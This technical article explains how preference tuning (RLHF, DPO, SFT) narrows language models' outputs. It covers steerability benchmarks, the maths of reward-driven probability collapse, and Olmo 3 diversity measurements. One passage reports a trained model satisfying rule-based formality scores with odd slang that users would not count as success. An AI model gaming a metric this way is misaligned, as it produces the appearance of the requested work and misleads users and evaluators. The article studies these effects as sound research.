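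A model can also cover a scale without doing what the user asks. Two image models in one test produced every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels was at most 0.1. A user who wanted a pale picture could eventually have got one with almost any request. Cheng and colleagues therefore report the median distance between request and result alongside coverage. For Qwen3-4B with five examples, it was 0.09.

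Among versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones covered more of the formality scale when the request contained no examples. Accuracy improved most between the smallest versions and then levelled off. The largest version still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected if requested and actual levels were unrelated and evenly spread. It is far smaller than current chatbots, so the trend may well continue in larger models.

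### Why the guarantee depends on the prompts

The sampling theorem uses a count of how often randomly drawn inputs produce an outcome. An input that the distribution never includes cannot affect this count, even if it reliably produces the outcome. In the formality experiment, a tester who sampled only plain requests would have concluded that Qwen3-4B could not cover the formality scale.

Rare but effective prompts cause a similar problem. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand always makes a chatbot write a blunt email, and that no other prompt ever does. A run of 528 draws would produce no blunt emails 59 per cent of the time. Under a 1 per cent threshold, this is not an error, because blunt emails make up only 0.1 per cent of the results. But a user who knew the prompt could get a blunt email whenever they wanted one.

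An average success rate can hide differences between prompts, just as it can between users. A tester can detect them by running each prompt several times and recording each prompt's success rate separately.

The theorem works for any distribution, so none of this is a fault in it. To find out what Barry could have reached, one could draw the prompts from messages that real users write when trying to change a chatbot's style, including messages with pasted examples. The result would then apply only to those users.

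### How far a persona moves

An older benchmark measures movement away from a model's default behaviour. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested 32 traits and beliefs, such as conscientiousness, risk-seeking and utilitarianism. They put statements expressing one side of a trait into the system prompt as principles to follow, then showed the model further statements and asked whether it would say them, yes or no.

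Their steerability index for one direction of a trait, after k statements, is

index = (D₀ − Dₖ) / R

D₀ is the distance between the model's default answers and the answers of a model that fully adopts the trait. Dₖ is the same distance after the k statements, and R is the distance between the two opposite extremes. All three are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If a model gives conscientious answers 60 per cent of the time by default and 80 per cent after steering, the index, (D₀ − Dₖ) / R, is roughly (0.4 − 0.2) / 1, or 0.2. A negative index means that the prompt moved the model's answers away from the trait.

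Miehling and colleagues tested six small tuned models. More statements generally moved a model further, and the more advanced models moved further with fewer statements. Many models were often easier to push away from a trait than towards it, and some resisted any push towards certain traits.

Part of the lopsidedness comes from how the index is calculated. In the paper's main example, utilitarianism, Llama 3.1 8B already gave utilitarian answers about 80 per cent of the time with no steering. The index could therefore never exceed about 0.2 for steering towards utilitarianism, but it could reach 0.8 for steering away from it. A model that already says almost everything a user wants would look unsteerable by this measure. Dividing by the largest change still possible in the chosen direction, instead of by the whole scale, would remove this effect.

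The benchmark also uses yes-or-no questions instead of testing what a model writes. A chatbot might answer "yes" when asked whether it would say something cold and aloof, then write a warm email. The researchers acknowledge that these answers only approximate how a model behaves when it writes freely.

### Side effects of asking

A model asked to make a text more difficult to read may also make it more formal. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure such unrequested changes by treating each text as a point whose coordinates are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A request to rewrite a text defines a goal point, and the rewritten text is at a different point.

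Write s for the original text, g for the goal and o for the output. The steering error is the straight-line distance between g and o. It has two components:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / (distance from s to g)

orthogonality = (error at right angles to the requested direction) / (distance from s to o)

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the model's movement that went into changes nobody asked for.

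For example, suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, but the model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. The model raised difficulty by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, and the unrequested change in formality was 0.3, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

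Over 2,048 rewriting requests, Llama 3.3 70B had a median orthogonality, which measures side effects, of 0.718, the best in its family. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Llama 3.1 came closer to the requested amount of change with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, but larger models generally reduced side effects only slightly.

Requests for harder-to-read text had the side effect of making Llama 3.3 70B's writing more formal, even when they did not mention formality. The model did worse when a request went against this tendency. Its median error was 0.535 for combinations such as "harder to read but less formal", compared with 0.404 when both traits were meant to move in the same direction. A style that separates two traits that usually occur together is therefore harder to reach than either trait alone. Barry's plain email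 to a magazine may have been an example, since business emails are usually polite and padded.

More elaborate prompts helped with calibration but did little to reduce the side effects. Sampling repeatedly worked better. When the researchers generated four rewrites with Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one nearest the goal, the median error fell to 0.404, below the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 achieved with one attempt. The smaller model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Each further doubling of the number of rewrites, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. A program used the goal's exact coordinates to pick the best rewrite each time, whereas a user would have to read all 128 to choose one.

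Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce the steering error directly, using only reading difficulty and formality. Average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, below the 0.210 from choosing the best of 128 rewrites. The average share of sideways movement did not improve, going from 0.147 to 0.160. However, the model had copied the original text in 13 per cent of cases before this training, which lowered the starting figure without doing what the user asked, because a copy has no sideways movement.

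The scores come from simple rules, which are easy to check but also easy to satisfy in odd ways. For example, nouns raise the formality score, while adverbs and interjections lower it. When asked to make one news story less formal, the trained model filled it with phrases like "totally getting roasted". The formality score fell as intended, and the reading-difficulty formula rated the text harder to read because its sentences were longer. A person who wanted a relaxed news story might not have counted this as success, so tests of style need human readers as well as formulas.

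### What these tests cannot show about tuning

None of these measurements can show what preference tuning removed. In the headline study, Vafa and colleagues drew every goal from a tuned model. If tuning had made blunt headlines so rare that the model produced one in 10,000, a set of 118 goals would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including any. Without one in the set, users would never have tried to reach one, and the model's score would not have fallen.

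Tuning that removes styles could even improve the score. A chatbot that always wrote the same polished email would score very well on a test that used its own emails as goals. Vafa and colleagues restricted a version of Stable Diffusion to a few random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of each picture, so that it could make fewer different pictures. Users came closer to their goals because there were fewer ways to miss, but the restricted model was worse at approximating pictures from other models.

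The other measures don't take their goals from the tuned model's outputs, so they could detect a gap. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, found that small models struggled to write casually without examples. But they tested only tuned language models, as did Miehling and colleagues and Chang and colleagues. A base model might have had the same trouble or worse, so the results don't show whether tuning caused it.

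### A test for what tuning removed

A direct test would draw goals from the base model or human writing, then try to reach them by prompting both the base model and its tuned version. No published study appears to have done this for styles or viewpoints, so this design is a proposal.

Each source of goals has a drawback. The base model could certainly produce its own text before tuning, but recent base models may have learned from chatbots' writing. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a base model unusually free of such writing. Human writing from before 2022 avoids the problem, but the base model may never have learned to imitate some of it. It would help to use both sources and check that the base model can continue each human text convincingly.

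A reachability test should target a kind of text rather than an exact string. A tester might sample a curt email from the base model, have several people describe what is distinctive about it, and then ask both the base model and the tuned model for an email in the same style on a different subject. Readers who do not know which model wrote each email would judge the results. Changing the subject prevents the prompt from dictating the text, and it removes the unfair advantage the base model would have if the target were words it had already produced.

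Equal effort on a base model and its tuned version requires more than identical prompts. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which compares 120 base models with their tuned versions, reports that removing the structured ending from a prompt reduced the probability base models gave to usable answers from about 90 per cent to below 10. A plain chat request would therefore put the base model at a disadvantage, while a document to continue might do the same to the tuned model, which was trained for conversation.

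*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of whether models can list all the acceptable answers to a problem, offers a partial solution. The researchers gave a base model and its tuned version the same plain-text prompt with three examples, and also ran the tuned model in its own chat template. With the shared prompt, both models did equally well. The base model often went on to invent new problems after answering, so the researchers cut off its output after the answer to keep the scoring fair.

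A test of reachability could follow the same plan and add a third condition, in which testers may use whatever format suits each model. They would have the same number of attempts, the same time and the same example texts for both models. The examples would resemble those in Spectrum Suite, a benchmark that measures steerability from examples. Testers could practise on one set of goals and take the test on another. If the tuned model reached a style from a plain document but not through its chat template, people who use the chat app could not get that style, but a developer who can bypass the template still could.

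For each goal there are four possible outcomes.

| Base model | Tuned model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Reached | The goal stayed reachable |
| Reached | Not reached | Post-training may have put it out of reach |
| Not reached | Reached | Post-training may have made it reachable |
| Not reached | Not reached | It was too hard for these testers, or neither model learned it |

Chance alone will produce some apparent losses. If each model has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of 200 goals, about 50 goals will look lost and another 50 will look gained with no real change. The number of losses is therefore informative only when compared with the number of gains, and testers should retry the apparent losses. They should also include goals drawn from the tuned model. If the base model failed on those as often as the tuned model failed on the base model's goals, tuning would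 have exchanged one set of reachable styles for another instead of shrinking the set.

Even a clear result could be due to any stage of post-training. To attribute it to preference tuning, testers would have to repeat the test on the checkpoints from just before and just after that stage, as they could with Olmo 3.

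## How preference tuning lowers the odds of an output

Suppose testers compared a model's checkpoints from before and after preference tuning and found that it could no longer write blunt emails. Training meant to reward good replies would have made a harmless style very rare, and part of the reason is mathematical. The RLHF objective has an exact optimal solution, in which a small difference in reward can become an enormous difference in probability.

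### The best solution to the RLHF problem

RLHF rewards a model for replies that score well and penalises it for moving away from its starting model. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y, p(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(p, p₀)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀. It is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the replies that p generates, and it is zero only when the two models give every reply the same probability.

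The number β sets the balance, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. This follows Dierking and colleagues' notation. Many papers instead multiply the penalty by β, so a β of 0.1 in those papers equals a β of 10 here.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, derive the solution in a few lines. Multiplying the whole expression by β doesn't change which p is best. The quantity to maximise is then the average, over the replies that p generates, of

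log[p₀(y) × exp(β × r(y))] − log p(y)

Now let Z be the sum of p₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) over all possible replies. Dividing by Z turns these weights into probabilities that add up to one. Call them q:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

In terms of q, the quantity to maximise is log Z − KL(p, q). Training cannot change log Z, and KL is never negative, so the best possible model has p equal to q. The tuned probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × reward).

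Comparing two replies, a and b, removes Z:

tuned odds of a against b = starting odds × exp(β × (reward of a − reward of b))

The same rule applies to a whole group of replies, such as all plain emails, if every reply in the group earns the same reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

### A stance that earns one point less

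Suppose people ask a model about a new airport, and 30 per cent of the starting model's replies oppose it. Those replies score 1 point lower than the others. The starting odds are 30 to 70, and tuning multiplies them by exp(−β). The share of opposing replies falls to about 14 per cent at a β of 1, 0.3 per cent at 5, and 0.002 per cent at 10.

But a user who wants the case against the airport will usually ask for it. Suppose a direct request would raise the probability of an opposing reply to 99 per cent in the starting model, but the reward still subtracts one point from every opposing reply.

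| β | Opposing replies without a request | Opposing replies with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30% | 99% |
| 1 | 14% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.4% |

The request still multiplies the odds of an opposing essay by 231 in every row. At a β of 10, however, the odds without the request are so low that the user would need about 670 replies for a 95 per cent chance of at least one opposing essay. To get such an essay in half of the replies, the user would need a prompt that gave odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of it in the starting model.

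The result is very different if the reward is higher when the model does what the user asked. Suppose an essay opposing the airport earns 1 point more than the alternatives when the user requests it. At a β of 5, more than 99.99 per cent of replies to the request would oppose the airport, even though only 0.3 per cent do so without the request. A model with a very narrow default can therefore still be easy to steer if the reward takes account of the request.

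A reward model can learn to score one-sided essays highly when users ask for them, because its input includes the prompt as well as the reply. But it needs training comparisons in which users asked for such essays and raters judged the replies by how well they met the request. If raters mark down one-sided essays even when users asked for them, the reward model will learn to do the same.

The penalty protects rare outputs very weakly, even though its purpose is to keep the model close to where it started. KL averages over the replies that the tuned model gives, so replies it has stopped giving hardly count. Dropping the opposing stance entirely and sharing its 30 per cent among the other replies would produce a KL of only 0.36. At a β of 5, the penalty would be 0.07 points, while the average reward would rise by 0.3. Dropping something that makes up 1 per cent of replies would produce a KL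 of just 0.01.

### How disagreement becomes a reward gap

Developers convert raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

chance that raters prefer a to b = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The reward gap is then the logarithm of the raters' odds. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 73 per cent of raters preferring one reply, and a 51 to 49 split gives a gap of only 0.04. Putting this into the solution for RLHF raises the raters' odds to the power β. For two replies that were equally likely before tuning, the majority's favourite ends up with the following share:

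| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | 99.98% |

At a β of 1, the model reproduces the split among the raters. At a β of 10, it gives the reply preferred by a 40 per cent minority less than 2 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the model would always give the majority's preferred reply, even if the majority were only 51 per cent. They call it preference collapse when a model practically ignores what a minority prefers. Such minorities need not be small. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which raters disagreed with each other or with researchers 23 and 37 per cent of the time.

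Even if β is 1 and the reward model is perfect, tuning multiplies the starting model's odds by the raters' odds. If the starting model suggests tea 99 per cent of the time and coffee 1 per cent, and 70 per cent of raters prefer coffee, the tuned model will suggest coffee only about 2 per cent of the time.

Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly models distribute probability before preference tuning by generating two replies to each of many prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The models very often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because each added token lowers a text's probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about viewpoints, since the probability of a viewpoint is the combined probability of all the replies that express it.

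Pooling also hides why people disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

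Suppose that 80 per cent of customers are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit when a reply mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 50. Mentioning the grant then produces an average benefit of 9.2 units per customer. But the comparisons record only which reply each person preferred, and four in five preferred the reply without the grant. At a β of 5, a reply mentioning the grant that had even odds before tuning would appear about 0.1 per cent of the time afterwards.

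Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a reply to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With two replies this amounts to a majority vote. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But the ranking usually matches the average benefit when disagreement affects every reply in much the same way, as random noise does.

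The problem also occurs in real data. In a set of comparisons released by Anthropic, half the labels reflect which reply was more helpful and half which was less harmful, but the reward model isn't given the standard used for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained on the harmlessness half. A model trained on both halves did so 25 per cent of the time, which matches neither set of labelling instructions.

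A low-income student can reveal some of this context by writing that their family can't afford tuition. With that fact in the prompt, the reward model could learn to favour replies about grants for students who say such things, but only if customers had written such messages.

Earlier work had shown that when users disagree, RLHF can leave the average user far worse off than the best possible model would. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* partly defends RLHF by attributing the most extreme losses to a mismatch between the replies that raters compare and those that the starting model tends to give. Developers could in principle reduce this mismatch. However, a minority's preferred reply can nearly disappear even when the model serves the average user well.

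### Raters' liking for familiar text

Some reward gaps have nothing to do with values. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour familiar wording even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like what they have encountered before and more readily believe text that is easy to read.

Their model of the reward adds a bonus for text that the base model already finds likely:

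reward = true quality + α × log p₀(y)

The weight α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution for RLHF gives

tuned probability ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality)

When α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, which strengthens the base model's existing bias towards more common outputs. If two openings for an email are equally good but have probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, an exponent of 2 reduces the rarer one to about 16 per cent, and an exponent of 5 reduces it to 1.4 per cent. This happens even if no rater dislikes the rarer opening. It could explain why so many emails open with a stock phrase such as "I hope this email finds you well".

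The test for this bias used 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply that a base model found more likely tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5.

These results are good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but they don't show how much tuning narrows a model. Replies matched on correctness still differ in other ways; for example, typical wording may be clearer. *Verbalized Sampling* also estimates α from the log-probability per token, while its formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If the bonus depends on the average log-probability per token, then for 100-token replies the exponent at a β of 10 is about 1.06, not 6.7. The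 bias would then matter mainly when the penalty is very weak. The paper's proposed way of prompting for more varied answers doesn't depend on this calculation.

### Why the objective tends towards a single kind of output

A model can concentrate on one kind of reply even when the reward is unbiased. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examine what perfect training would produce when several kinds of reply are good. They want a model to give high probability to every high-reward mode, or cluster of likely outputs, but find that the best solution to the usual objective often has only one such mode.

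One reason preference tuning can lower an output's odds so much is that the odds change exponentially with the difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight of 0.001 (a β of 1,000) as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring reply more than 10^43 times as likely as one that was equally likely before tuning. Reward models are noisy, so a gap of that size between two good emails could easily be due to chance.

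The other reason applies when two replies earn exactly equal rewards, as correct answers to checkable tasks often do. Tuning then doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. If a model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, it will still do so after training, whatever the value of β. A rare kind of reply that scores even slightly worse becomes rarer relative to common ones.

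A rare kind of output can become more likely than a common kind only if it scores better and the penalty is weak enough. In one simulation, a reply with a reward of 1 started out about seven times less likely than a reply with a reward of 0.75. The better reply becomes more likely once β exceeds about 7.6. A weak penalty can therefore make a rare style that raters love common, as well as making a style they find slightly worse very unlikely.

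GX-Chen and colleagues argue that lost variety depends more on the strength of the KL penalty and the size of the reward gaps than on the penalty's direction, which is a common explanation. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's replies. Forward KL averages over the starting model's replies, so dropping any of them incurs a very large penalty. Direction still has some effect in the airport example under GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas. Without a request for the opposing stance, a forward penalty at a β of 5 would leave it at about 5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a standard penalty of the same weight. But at a β of 1,000, even the forward penalty would leave only 0.03 per cent.

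*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to disagree, concluding that the penalty prevents collapse. It proves that the best solution under a KL penalty gives a non-zero probability to every output that had one in the starting model. The proof is sound, but even a probability of one in 10^43 would satisfy it, so it does not show that an output stays reachable.

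### How DPO narrows a model

DPO aims at the same best solution by using the formula backwards. If a tuned model is the best solution for some reward, then that reward must be

r(y) = (1/β) × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt, so DPO can treat the change in the model's probability of each reply as a reward. It adjusts the weights until these implied rewards predict the raters' choices.

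Preference tuning can lower an output's odds more than the formula suggests. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one reply, a specific, finite reward gap fits their choices best. But if every rater prefers the same reply, a larger gap always fits better. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the usual loss for fitting preferences may then have no minimum, so they add a term to their version to give it one. A dataset with only one judgement per pair looks unanimous on every pair, even if a second rater would have disagreed.

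An implied gap of 5 already predicts a unanimous choice with 99.3 per cent confidence. At a β of 10, reaching that gap requires changing the odds between the two replies by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. In practice, the model applies the same weights to many similar pairs, so conflicting judgements partly offset one another. Developers also stop training long before the gap becomes infinite. Still, the number of training steps can matter as much as β.

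DPO's loss also depends only on how much the chosen reply's probability changes relative to the rejected reply's. Training can therefore lower the loss by cutting the chosen reply's probability to half its original value and the rejected reply's to a tenth. The lost probability goes to other replies, which raters may never have compared.

### How supervised fine-tuning narrows a model

SFT uses no reward and no penalty for moving away from the base model, so its effect on variety depends on the example replies. Dierking and colleagues point out that when each prompt has only one example reply, the best solution gives that reply a probability of one. If the data contains many different replies to the same prompt, the best solution reproduces their proportions.

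As Lambert explains, SFT minimises forward KL, which pushes a model to cover every kind of reply in the fine-tuning data. That data doesn't include everything the base model could do. If all the examples are polished assistant prose, SFT will teach the model the full range of that style and make blunt emails less likely. In Lambert's illustration, reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than SFT, because it can shift the replies it samples towards higher reward without disturbing the rest.

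In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether SFT inherently makes a model's outputs less varied. They fine-tuned four small tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys and measured how often two answers to the same question matched. Before this, three of the models' answers typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. With enough training examples, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, where some models began with more variety than people and others with less, SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

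SFT can therefore restore variety as well as remove it, at least for the kinds of questions in its training data. This helps explain why studies disagree about which stage narrows a model most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, while Skobelev and colleagues cite Karouzos and colleagues' finding that some model families lose more diversity during SFT. Both results can be right because developers train on different examples.

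### Where the formula stops

The formula treats every prompt separately. It gives the best distribution of replies to a question about an airport, given their rewards, and training on questions about railways doesn't change that result. But a real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so training it to avoid one-sided essays on airports might also affect its essays on railways, or its ability to interpret a request for a one-sided essay at all. Dierking and colleagues found that the effects of one-sided training spread to topics they had left out, which the formula could not have predicted because it doesn't cover prompts that never appear in training.

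It also describes an optimum that real training may never reach. A model in RLHF learns from the replies it generates. Once a stance appears in only 0.3 per cent of those replies, training has few chances to reduce it further. Similarly, a rare reply that would earn a high reward may never come up, in which case the model can't learn that it is good.

Developers don't always hold β fixed, either. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target for KL and adjusted the penalty during training to stay near it. Such a target limits how far the model can move overall, however large the reward gaps are. The lecture also shows a healthy training run with no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the formula's optimum would contain only the highest-scoring replies, but stopping early can limit the narrowing. Xiao and colleagues accept that early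 stopping reduces the bias they describe, but object that the model is still moving toward the wrong optimum.

The formula also takes the rewards as given. The reward model used to train Barry's ChatGPT may have scored a draft higher for obeying the ban on "reaching out", or it may have given more reward for sounding courteous. The formula is consistent with both, and we can't check which is true because OpenAI has not published the reward model.

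## Less varied answers and unreachable answers

The formula predicts that a tuned model's answers will vary less than its base model's, and many studies have found that they do. Researchers call this diversity collapse: after post-training, a model's repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. It is tempting to conclude that users can no longer get the answers that have stopped appearing. That conclusion needs three premises:

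1. Post-training makes a model's repeated answers to the same prompt less varied.
2. Some of the answers that disappear were worth having.
3. No prompt that a user would plausibly write brings them back.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, and the second holds for some tasks but not others. The third needs evidence that a diversity score can't provide, because researchers usually compute the score from many answers to a single prompt. In the earlier airport example, a model rewarded for following requests almost never opposed the airport by default, so its answers would look uniform. But anyone could get the opposing essay by asking for it.

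A high score proves just as little. A model could write sixteen very different essays about the airport, all of them in favour.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The other six, called RL-Zero, went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

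The researchers used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written-out reasoning, and applied four measures to what was left:

- Lexical variety is the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length.
- Semantic variety is the average distance in meaning between two answers. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists.
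- Logical variety depends on whether answers imply or contradict each other. It is near 0 if they all imply each other, near 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if they contradict each other on balance.
- The Vendi score estimates the number of effectively different answers. If eight answers were identical and the other eight were also identical but completely unlike the first eight, the score would be 2.

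Lexical and semantic variety can move in opposite directions. On story writing, the Think line's lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the finished model used a wider range of words to tell more similar stories.

The table gives the change in semantic variety at each stage, as a share of the base model's and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
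|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

SFT reduced variety more than DPO did on every task in the Think line and on nine of the 15 in the Instruct line, so preference tuning was often not the main cause of the loss, at least directly. However, the Think line's SFT examples came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and R1's own training had included rewards for general preferences. Some of the loss listed under SFT in the table may therefore be an indirect effect of preference tuning.

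The Instruct figures also need careful interpretation, because that line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. This second round of SFT used examples from more sources and, on the median task, restored 40 per cent of the variety that the first round had removed, which left more for DPO to remove.

The order of losses also varies by task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Instruct line lost 8 per cent at SFT and 48 per cent at DPO. That fits a study by Liu, summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, that attributes the loss to DPO. The study found that, after tuning, the answers to 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions had only one distinct meaning per question.

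RL-Zero's 93 per cent is only limited evidence in favour of reinforcement learning, since these models probably kept their variety partly because training had changed them so little. They answered 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, while it preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time.

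### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

Some variety is lost only because the tuned model makes fewer mistakes, and this loss is harmless. If a base model gives six different answers to a sum, at least five are wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. Any drop in variety that also appears among the correct answers is a real narrowing, and the rest of the drop comes from removing mistakes.

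The share of the fall due to real narrowing depended heavily on the task. It was 83 per cent on a test of following formatting instructions, 57 to 64 per cent in maths, and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The paper gives 38 per cent for MBPP, another programming set, but its printed averages for the finished models imply 62 to 65 per cent. On the school maths problems, even the base model's correct answers varied little. By the Vendi score, they amounted to only 1.7 effectively different answers, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished models.

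Questions about values have no answer key, so this check can't be applied to them. On PRISM, a set of prompts used to test whether a model imposes one perspective on contested topics, both finished models lost 78 per cent of the base model's semantic variety. The Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6.

The 78 per cent fall could mean that a model lost several viewpoints, or that it kept them all and gave most of them in the same format. On the logical measure, the base model scored 1.09 and Think 1.04, so Think's answers to the same question still contradicted each other on balance, while Instruct's score fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was expressing different positions or being inconsistent, and they acknowledge that their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost.

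### What switching off the reasoning can show

The paper's abstract concludes that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining. The main evidence comes from giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered straight away. This barely changed the variety of the answers on most tasks. On PRISM, semantic variety rose from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

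The paper says that suppressing the reasoning never restored variety, but its results for summaries contradict this. On Reddit posts, semantic variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. But quality also fell sharply. An AI judge preferred the Think model's news summaries to human-written ones 98 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 50 per cent without it, so much of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries.

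The bigger problem is that the researchers never asked for variety, for example by requesting another perspective, a list of positions or a different kind of story. The experiment shows that one change to the format usually fails to restore variety, but it can't support a conclusion about every prompt a user might type.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling, a prompting method that does ask for variety. The model writes several answers in one reply and gives a probability for each. For example, a user who wants a story about a bear would ask for five, sampled at random from all the stories the model might tell. In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, and lowering this threshold makes the answers more varied.

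The method is based on the idea that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. The most typical response to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one very familiar joke, but a typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set, which may resemble the distribution the base model learned. When the researchers asked directly for a US state, models kept choosing ones like California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text.

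Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic variety as asking directly, for the same total number of answers. It recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety, and human ratings rose by 25.7 per cent. The gains were larger for more capable models. Anyone can type this prompt into a chat app, so the result is direct evidence that users can recover some of the lost variety without retraining.

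The probabilities may not matter much. *Verbalized Sampling* treats them as the most important part of the method, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers in a list worked about as well or better. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent with a plain list of up to 100 items and 78 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of the benefit may come from the model being able to see what it has already listed and avoid repeating it.

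More variety also doesn't guarantee the answer someone wants. Barry could request five emails, each with a probability below 0.10, and get five differently worded sales pitches. The results for creative writing measure how much the answers differ from each other, and five emails can differ a lot without any of them being plain.

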